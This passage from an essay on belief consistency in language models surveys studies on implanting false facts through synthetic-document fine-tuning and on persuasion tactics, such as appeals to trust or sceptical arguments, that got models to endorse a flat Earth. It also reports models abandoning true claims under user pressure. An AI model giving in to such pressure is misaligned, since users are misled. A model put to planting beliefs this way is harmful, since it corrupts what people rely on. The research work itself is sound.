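Part of this disagreement comes from different standards. The study of contracts assumed only that a rational agent prefers more money to less, so an attitude to risk could explain many choices. Pal and colleagues told the models which goal to pursue and measured how far they fell short of it. In Smolin and Wilder's formula, a model that answers too readily could also have one degree of belief that it is right, rather than two, and a large offset in favour of answering.

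The models differ as well. All seven of Pal and colleagues' models are older than the strongest ones in Smolin and Wilder's study, which found that weaker models were much less consistent. Smolin and Wilder's prompts also kept the evidence the same, whereas a market price or a user's objection is new information that might reasonably change a model's credence. But a model that has only moved its credence toward the market price shouldn't bet on the opposite side, so new information can't explain all of Pal and colleagues' results.

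### What a decision adds to a stated probability

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models' diagnoses were consistent with the probabilities they gave. They gave the models patient information from four medical data sets, on heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children. They asked a model for the probability of a condition in one conversation, and in a separate one asked it to diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide.

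The main test doesn't require knowing the model's preferences. If a stated probability reflects all the model's information about a patient's condition, the model's decision should add none. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30 per cent probability of having a condition, then diagnoses it in 50 of them. If 20 of those 50 turn out to have it, and only 10 of the other 50, the decisions separated the sick from the healthy better than the stated probabilities did, so the model seems to have had information that those probabilities left out.

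All four versions of the models that Yamin and colleagues tested failed on all four data sets. The size of the failure varied. They measured how much better a separate program could predict who was ill when it knew the model's decision as well as the stated probability. On average, its error fell by this much:

| Model | Reduction in prediction error |
|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% |
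| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% |

Yamin and colleagues read this as showing that stated probabilities are imperfect but close summaries for the strongest models.

However, the failures may not show hidden knowledge. The model stated its probability in one conversation and decided in another, and it may have reasoned differently each time. If each reading of the evidence is slightly inaccurate, two readings will predict the patient's condition better than one. Smolin and Wilder later applied a similar test using an estimate of $z$ from all 16 answers instead of one stated probability. For highly capable models, the decisions contained very little information beyond that estimate, as one would expect if much of the earlier gap was noise.

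Yamin and colleagues also tested whether choices moved in one direction as the stated probability rose. The choices clearly did so in nine of the 16 combinations of model and data set. In six others, the choices may have stayed level in places. Only Llama's choices about fever clearly moved the wrong way at some point.

The models did worse at making their probabilities agree with one another. Suppose a model says that there is a 40 per cent chance that a patient smokes, a 30 per cent chance of disease if so and a 10 per cent chance if not. The overall chance of disease must then be

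$$0.4 \times 0.3 + 0.6 \times 0.1 = 0.18.$$

When Yamin and colleagues asked for all four numbers, the models usually broke this rule by more than a simple program trained on the patients' data did. Models that did well on decisions were not reliably better at following the rule. Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* that language models' probabilities are not always consistent with each other.

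An agent can therefore have a usable degree of belief in each of several claims even if those degrees are incoherent as a set. The historian's credences in her 50 claims were incoherent, but she could still act sensibly on any one of them.

### Giving up the shape of the Earth

A model that changes its answer under pressure may have had one belief and lost it. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tried to talk models out of five claims that people almost never give up: the Earth is round, people landed on the Moon, Madrid is the capital of Spain, evolution is true, and 2 + 2 = 4. They tested eight models in autumn 2025 and eight successors in February 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2.

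The conversations used up to 20 different moves. Some appealed to friendship or trust. Others were sceptical arguments, which ran roughly as follows:

1. The model affirms that the Earth is round only because its training data does.
2. If the data is wrong, the model is wrong, and it has no independent way to check.
3. So it should be equally uncertain about every claim, including this one.

Other moves were to quote the model's earlier concessions back to it or to criticise how it argued, and none included evidence about the shape of the Earth.

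Sokol and colleagues got every model to either endorse a false claim or suspend judgment about the true one. Appeals to friendship and trust were enough for all eight of the earlier models. DeepSeek Reasoner said that the Earth is flat after a user asked it to take a risk "just between us". Some of the newer models rejected such appeals and held out longer, but gave in to sceptical arguments and criticism of their reasoning. A person who couldn't answer those arguments might still say, "I can't tell you what's wrong with that, but the Earth is round", but no model did this when it gave in.

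This result differs from finding incompatible beliefs. Someone who believes at noon that the Earth is round and at one o'clock that it's flat has changed their mind, and may never have believed both at once. If the same model answers in a new conversation that the Earth is round, we have to decide whether the two conversations belong to one believer.

It's also unclear whether the model came to believe that the Earth is flat. GPT-4o described a sun that circles above us like a lamp, but a novelist could write the same thing without believing it. Sokol and colleagues told the models not to treat the claim as a supposition, and excluded answers that openly did so, but they acknowledge that a model might have pretended without showing it. One could test this by asking the model, later in the same conversation, to plan the shortest flight from Santiago to Sydney. If it used the ordinary route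 over the far south, which makes sense only on a globe, its talk of a flat Earth would resemble my polite talk about the man with the gold tooth.

Sokol and colleagues ran each conversation five times and recorded a failure if the model gave in during any run, so their results don't show how often models gave in. They also didn't test the same arguments on people. Smolin and Wilder measured how well one number predicts a model's typical answers, and a model could do very well on that test even if a persistent user could get it to abandon correct arithmetic.

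### One believer or several

When Lewis gave one answer on the street and another on the train, nobody doubted that both answers came from the same man. With a language model this is less obvious. Wilder, in a post on what he calls "LLM psychology", asks whether a belief belongs to the model alone, to the model with a particular set of instructions, or to the model with a whole conversation behind it. Chalmers, Beckmann and Butlin, and Goldstein and Lederman, whom Smolin and Wilder cite on this question, distinguish three main candidates:

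- the trained model, whose weights are the same in every conversation;
- one instance, meaning the model together with the text of one conversation;
- something in between, such as the model while it is playing a particular persona.

Whether conflicting answers count as an inconsistency or a disagreement can depend on whether we attribute beliefs to a model's weights or to its instances. Suppose a model tells one tourist that the museum is open on Mondays and tells another that it is closed then. If the beliefs belong to the weights, one believer has contradicted itself. If they belong to the instances, there are two believers who at most disagree, as two hotel clerks might.

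To test how much instances differ, Smolin and Wilder gave Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 thirty cases from each setting. They had each model write five separate lines of reasoning about each case, without asking for a number, and then asked five times for a probability after each line. About half the variation in the 25 answers about a case came from which line of reasoning the model had written. Answers that followed one line of reasoning helped predict answers that followed a different line about the same case, but answers that followed the same line were usually better predictors.

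So an instance's own text matters a good deal, at least in those two models, neither of which was the strongest in the study. Yet instances also have much in common. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) repeatedly asked models the same questions, chosen so that ambiguity or indifference could not explain a contradiction. The most advanced models rarely contradicted themselves, though models further trained on a narrow task often did. If each conversation had its own beliefs, largely independent of the weights, the most advanced models should have contradicted themselves much more often.

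The answer may also depend on the belief. A model's belief that Paris is the capital of France, if it has one, is present in nearly every conversation, so it is reasonable to ascribe it to the weights. Its estimate that a patient has a 20 per cent chance of kidney disease comes from that patient's record and a few paragraphs of reasoning, and is confined to one conversation. We similarly distinguish a company's policy from what one employee expects to happen this afternoon.

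Counting two believers is an easy way to remove any inconsistency, as is refusing to call one of the states a belief. It would be silly to say that Lewis on the street and Lewis on the train were two believers, because he carried his memories from one place to the other and changed his mind as soon as he put his beliefs together. Two conversations with a model normally share no memory, and nothing brings them together unless a person or a program does. This gives some support to the view that instances are separate believers, apart from the fact that it removes the inconsistency. That support would be weaker for a system that keeps notes from one conversation and reads them in the next.

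One could also copy both conversations about the museum into a third. If the model noticed the conflict there and settled on one answer, it would resolve it much as Lewis did, but only in that conversation. The first two could continue as before, whereas Lewis no longer acted on his old beliefs about Nassau Street once he had corrected them.

A user might also ask a model to play a persona, such as a sailor who believes the Earth is flat. Wilder asks whether the model is better understood as a platform that can simulate several agents, each with its own beliefs, or as one agent that may have its own beliefs beneath the personas. On the first view, the sailor's disagreement with the model's usual assistant persona is not a fault in the model. On the second, there is also a fact about what the model itself believes, and researchers might find signs of it in what the sailor does. For example,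 a sailor who talks of the world's edge but plots a course that works only on a globe would be relying on information that the persona denies.

It may not matter to someone who relies on the model whether its instances count as one believer or several. If a company uses one instance to sell Monday tickets and another to turn visitors away on Mondays, it has a problem either way. A bookmaker who could find instances with different credences could sell them bets that together are certain to lose money, and the account's owner would pay for both.

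### Three authors and a majority

Contradictions could also get into a model through its training text. Hofweber and colleagues pointed out that this text contradicts itself. But a model that combines the opinions of many authors could become inconsistent even if each author is perfectly consistent. Suppose three travel writers have written about Mondays in the same town:

| | Is the museum open? | Does the ferry run? | Is the museum open *and* does the ferry run? |
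|---|---|---|---|
| First author | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second author | Yes | No | No |
| Third author | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each row is consistent except the last. Philosophers who study group decisions call this pattern the discursive dilemma. If a model learned to predict what these authors would say and always gave the most likely answer, it would say that the museum is open, that the ferry runs, and that these aren't both true, though none of the authors holds that combination of views.

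The model's probabilities can still be coherent. It would give two thirds to the museum, two thirds to the ferry and one third to both, and a single coherent credence function can assign all three values. Averaging coherent credences always gives a coherent result. The inconsistency appears only when the model turns each probability into a yes or no, much as the historian's beliefs became inconsistent because she believed every claim that was likely enough.

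If the model instead picked its answers at random according to these probabilities, and a user asked each question in a separate conversation, there would be eight possible sets of answers. Four of them are consistent, and their chances add up to

$$\frac{4}{27}+\frac{4}{27}+\frac{4}{27}+\frac{2}{27} = \frac{14}{27}.$$

The user would therefore get inconsistent answers about 48 per cent of the time.

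Within one conversation, a good predictor of text would do better, ending up consistent whichever answers it starts with. If it has said that the museum is open and the ferry runs, only the first author could have written both answers, so it should say yes to the third question. If it has said that the museum is open but the ferry doesn't run, it must be continuing the second author, so it should say no.

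This fits the results of *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), which compared the probabilities models gave in separate conversations with those they gave within a single one. Across conversations, the models' answers often broke three rules: the probabilities of all the alternatives add up to 1, a claim is no more likely than anything it implies, and two descriptions of the same event get the same probability. Within a single conversation, the stronger models mostly obeyed these rules. But a model that can see its earlier answers might just adjust later ones to match, as a person would, so the finding doesn't show that the model is working out which author to imitate.

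The idea of many authors also helps explain a result about models trained only to predict text. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes’ Theorem?* measured how such models, from five families, change their credences when they receive evidence. Larger and more capable models came closer to Bayes' theorem, the rule for how evidence should change a credence. A model that is better at predicting many consistent authors should have more coherent probabilities. Learning the text better shouldn't have this effect if contradictions in the text simply passed into the model's credences.

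This explanation accounts less easily for a model that forecasts an event at 70 per cent and then bets on the wrong side at the market's price. Perhaps people who write about forecasts reason differently from people who write about bets, and the model imitates whichever kind of writing the prompt resembles. But that could explain almost any mismatch unless someone knows what the authors claimed, and nobody knows this for ordinary training text because it comes from too many people. An experimenter could instead invent the authors, decide what each believes about a fictional town, write their texts, and train a model on them. If the three-author explanation is right, contradictions between separate conversations should become more common as more of the authors disagree, and should disappear when they all agree.

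## Language models taught a false fact

Researchers can deliberately put incompatible content into a model by inventing a falsehood and training the model on it. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this with 24 falsehoods in *Believe It or Not*, usually one per model. In most cases the model had already learned something incompatible, so we can ask whether the new claim replaced the old one or was added alongside it.

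### Forty thousand invented documents

Their main method was fine-tuning on synthetic documents, which are texts that another language model writes for the purpose:

1. The researchers describe, in several paragraphs, a world in which the false claim is true, including its background and consequences.
2. A language model lists kinds of document that might exist in that world, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. It then writes and revises many documents of each kind, all of which treat the claim as settled.
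3. The researchers train the model on 40,000 of these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages, by having it predict the text. The web pages help to stop it from mentioning the claim in unrelated conversations.

For comparison, they tried two quicker methods. One stated the falsehood in the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation), using the most effective of 20 versions. The other, AlphaEdit, changes selected weights to link a subject to something new, such as linking "the capital of France" to Rome. Most of the tests used Meta's Llama 3.3 70B model.

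| Kind of falsehood | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Events after the model's training data ended | 5 | An uprising against the Assad regime failed in December 2024 |
| Earlier events | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion rights from the state constitution in August 2022 |
| Subtle technical claims | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Egregious claims | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of the distance |

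They then tested whether a model used the claim in related tasks, whether it maintained the claim when challenged, and whether its activations for the claim resembled those for true statements. In the first two tests, another language model judged whether each answer matched the false account or the true one.

### An inverse-cube law of gravity

The falsehood about gravity was that Newton had discovered an inverse-cube law. Llama must already have learned the inverse-square law, along with many facts that don't fit the new one, such as these:

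- An object dropped near the ground accelerates at 9.8 metres per second squared.
- The Moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as the ground is.
- The Moon takes about 27 days to go round the Earth.

If the Moon is at distance $r$ and gravity accelerates it by $a$, one circuit takes

$$T = 2\pi\sqrt{\frac{r}{a}}.$$

The inverse-square law makes $a$ equal to $9.8/60^2$, which gives 27 days. The inverse-cube law makes it $9.8/60^3$, which gives about 211 days. So the three facts and the inverse-cube law cannot all be true, though any three of the four can. A model could keep using all four for a long time if no question required combining them, as Lewis did with his beliefs about the street and the railroad.

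The fine-tuned model used the inverse-cube law to solve physics problems. The law also affected the model's estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. But when Slocum and colleagues showed it a text that stated the law and asked what was false, it picked out the law.

The researchers also presented models with facts that contradicted an implanted claim, as one might tell the model taught a false law of gravity how long a month is. The models generally kept the false claim. They often replied that the matter required "a nuanced understanding", but rejected neither claim and didn't explain how both could be true.

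Another model, Qwen3-32B, did include two incompatible claims in its reasoning without help. It had learned from synthetic documents that cakes bake best at 450°F, but its written reasoning sometimes mentioned that 350°F was the common advice. In one case it acknowledged the advice and still chose 450°F. Across six falsehoods, Qwen switched from one claim to the other partway through its reasoning at most 10 per cent of the time, and longer reasoning made little difference.

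### Which falsehoods held under challenge

The fine-tuned Llama held to the false claim about Kansas much more firmly than to the one about gravity. Voters had rejected the amendment, with 59 per cent against it, but the documents reported that it had passed by 52 to 48. Slocum and colleagues told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. It still answered that the amendment had passed. Given the same instruction, a Llama that had the false claim only in its system prompt answered that voters had rejected the amendment.

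They then told the fine-tuned model that another model with false beliefs had written its earlier answer, and asked it to find the mistake. It made a muddled objection to a detail about a six-week abortion ban and repeated that the amendment had passed.

In another test, a second model argued against the claim over four turns, and most fine-tuned models kept defending it. But in the published debate about Kansas, the challenger argues only that such a narrow win could hardly have changed the law so quickly, and never mentions the real result. A model could defend the claim in that debate with a coherent story, without addressing anything it had learned earlier about the vote.

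When challenged, the fine-tuned models generally kept affirming the invented events and the subtle technical claims, but they stopped affirming several of the egregious claims. The probability that the original model assigned to the false answer predicted the outcome fairly well, with an $R^2$ near 0.6 on most measures. Even so, a model could affirm an egregious claim in most of its direct answers. A model trained on the claim that programmers widely use an "ignore below" comment to make reviewers skip part of their code affirmed it in 80 per cent of its answers to open questions. The figure fell to 50 per cent when the researchers repeated 2,000 documents instead of using 40,000 different ones, for the same amount of training.

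Training on paraphrases of a single description worked about as well as training on varied documents when the questions were direct, but much worse when a task only touched on the claim. AlphaEdit had a similar weakness, often implanting one aspect of a falsehood without the rest. It made no clear difference whether the documents cited well-known institutions or nobody at all. *Layer of Truth* examines how much false text it takes to change a model's answers, using false claims written in five styles, from social media posts to academic prose.

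Slocum and colleagues found similar results beyond Llama 3.3, in other families of models with between 1 and 72 billion weights. Larger models adopted the falsehoods at least as readily as smaller ones, and GPT-4.1, the most capable model tested, adopted them very readily. The researchers caution that later models might learn to question their own beliefs more effectively.

### Whether the old belief is still there

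The best evidence that the implanted belief replaces the original one comes from probes that Slocum and colleagues trained on ordinary true and false statements. For most of the falsehoods, the probes classified the implanted claim as true and the original claim as false. If the model had gained a second belief while keeping the first, one might expect a probe to classify both as true.

However, the probes gave much the same result when the falsehood was only in the system prompt, and models prompted this way often abandoned it when challenged. The probes may therefore have detected what the model was treating as true in that conversation, which is closer to acceptance than to belief.

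A stricter test used a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, in which the researchers had implanted 20 falsehoods and 20 truths. They trained a probe on all but one of the subjects to find a single direction in the model's activations that separated false statements from true ones, including the implanted ones. They then tested it on the subject they had left out. If the probe fails, this kind of probe can't distinguish the implanted falsehood from an ordinary truth. It failed for all the events after the training data ended and for three of the five earlier events, but it identified most of the others.

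The later events can't show whether a false belief replaced a true one, though, because the model had never learned what really happened. The three earlier events are better evidence, but the model had probably read far less about them than about gravity. The probe's success with the other falsehoods doesn't prove that the model disbelieved them, either. The synthetic documents used words such as "surprising" much more often than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have detected traces of that.

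Slocum and colleagues tested whether the fine-tuned models were only playing along by comparing them with an unmodified model told to pretend that a falsehood was true. The unmodified model did so in reply to direct questions, but often stopped when told to examine its reasoning or when the false answer would have caused real harm. In both situations, the fine-tuned models kept to the earlier events and the subtle claims much more often. This is good evidence that they weren't just following an instruction to pretend.

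Warnings in the training documents had surprisingly little effect. The researchers put a note at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. The model could identify such documents as false when asked, but training on them still implanted all the claims except some of the egregious ones. People in the warehouse fire experiment likewise kept using a message after reading its correction. When the researchers instead trained the model on conversations in which it was told to pretend, it went back to the truth once they removed those instructions. They suggest that this training changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers.

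The model taught the inverse-cube law is the clearest case of two contents that guide different tasks. It used the law in calculations but rejected it when asked to look for errors, so at least some of its earlier information about gravity must have survived. In Elga and Rayo's terms, its table needs one row for solving problems and another for criticising a text. Slocum and colleagues may have missed similar cases because they discarded any answer that didn't clearly favour one account, which could include answers that mixed the two.

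If a model always gives the false answer, training may have erased the true fact, or the model may still store it but always use the false one. A model's return to the true answer after reading it in a search result doesn't show which happened. Slocum and colleagues gave fine-tuned models a web page with the true account, and many switched to it, but a page with the false account changed the unmodified model's answers about as much.

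Retraining would be a better test. Suppose researchers implant 100 falsehoods, train the model on the truth about 50 of them, and then ask about the other 50. If the Kansas amendment is among those other 50 and the model now reports that 59 per cent of voters rejected it, that figure must have survived in its weights, because the retraining didn't include it. The researchers would have to ask for details like this percentage, since a model could answer "rejected" just by learning to reverse the implanted claims.

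### How a model keeps a character's belief apart from the facts

A model that keeps two incompatible claims needs a way to use the right one at the right time. Researchers have studied how models do this within a single text, using stories in which a character is mistaken or knows only part of what happened.

In one story from Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. Neither sees what the other does. When someone asks what Carla believes the cup contains, Llama 3 70B finds the answer roughly as follows:

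1. While reading the story, it marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind.
2. At the word "coffee", it stores the marks for Carla and the cup together with the mark for the second drink.
3. At the question, it uses the marks for Carla and the cup to look back to that place, and retrieves "second drink".
4. It uses "second drink" to look back again, and retrieves the word "coffee".

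To check the last two steps, they ran the model on another story, in which Carla came first and poured tea, and copied its activations at the end of the question into the original run. Copying from one of the last layers changed the answer to "tea". Copying from a middle layer changed it to "beer", which was wrong for both stories. Beer was the first drink in the original story, so they had evidently copied a pointer to the first drink.

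If the story says that Carla can see Bob, the model creates another mark that lets it look back to what Bob did and add that to what Carla believes. If she can't see him and someone asks her about his bottle, the right answer is "unknown".

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, studied how a language model handles texts in which a character's belief conflicts with the facts. A typical text says that Anna believes a cup is blue but that it is really red. They located two parts of the model's activations. One, which they call the value slot, holds a colour. The other, the router, acts at the end of the question and selects whether the answer comes from Anna's belief or from reality.

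The same slot holds the colour whether a question is about Anna's belief or about reality. Steele and colleagues found the slot using questions about her belief, and altering it also changed answers about reality. Across three families of models, the effect was between 87 and 95 per cent as large as for questions about her belief.

To test the router, Steele and colleagues copied the relevant activations from a text describing someone's belief about an object of another colour, such as a green hat, into a question about the cup. The answer changed from red to blue every time, never to green. The copied activations must therefore have selected Anna's belief without carrying over the colour from the other text. A separate router selected what was really the case, and neither router worked well in place of the other. When the researchers removed the belief router from the model OLMo-2, its accuracy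 on questions about the character's belief fell from 96 per cent to zero.

### Someone else's belief and one's own

A model that answers "blue" about Anna and "red" about the cup doesn't have inconsistent beliefs, because Anna can believe the cup is blue when it is red. Similarly, a historian can explain Ptolemy's astronomy without thinking that the Sun goes round the Earth. Even "red" needn't be the model's own belief, because the cup exists, and is red, only in the story. Steele and colleagues take no position on whether anything they found counts as a belief.

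The same mechanism might still be able to keep a model's own incompatible contents apart. The value slot isn't reserved for other people's opinions, since it is used for both Anna's belief and the facts. A model could keep both laws of gravity and have something like a router select one for calculating and the other for finding errors. Slocum and colleagues found that the probe that separated implanted falsehoods from truths relied partly on activations typical of hypothetical scenarios. This hints at such a separation, because the model may represent some implanted claims as it represents suppositions.

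But the comparison is limited, because both colours are in the text given to the model, whereas both laws of gravity would have to come from its weights. The questions about the cup also make clear whether they are about Anna's belief or the facts, but a physics problem doesn't specify which law of gravity to use.

One could test the idea in the model taught the inverse-cube law by using stories like Anna's to find the router for reality, then copying the router's activations into an ordinary physics problem. If the model then calculated with the inverse-square law, the old law would have survived, and the same routing could select it. If nothing changed, the old law might be gone, or the model might separate the two laws in some other way.

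A positive result would not show whether the model believed both laws. It might represent the inverse-cube law as a claim made in certain documents, just as it represents blue as something Anna thinks. Its information would then be consistent, but it would have the bad habit of calculating with a claim it attributes to someone else. Researchers could test for this by asking the model to plan a satellite's orbit for a customer who will lose the satellite if the calculation uses the wrong law. A model that only attributed the inverse-cube law to the documents should calculate with the inverse square, just as the models that were pretending often returned to the truth when a false answer would do harm.
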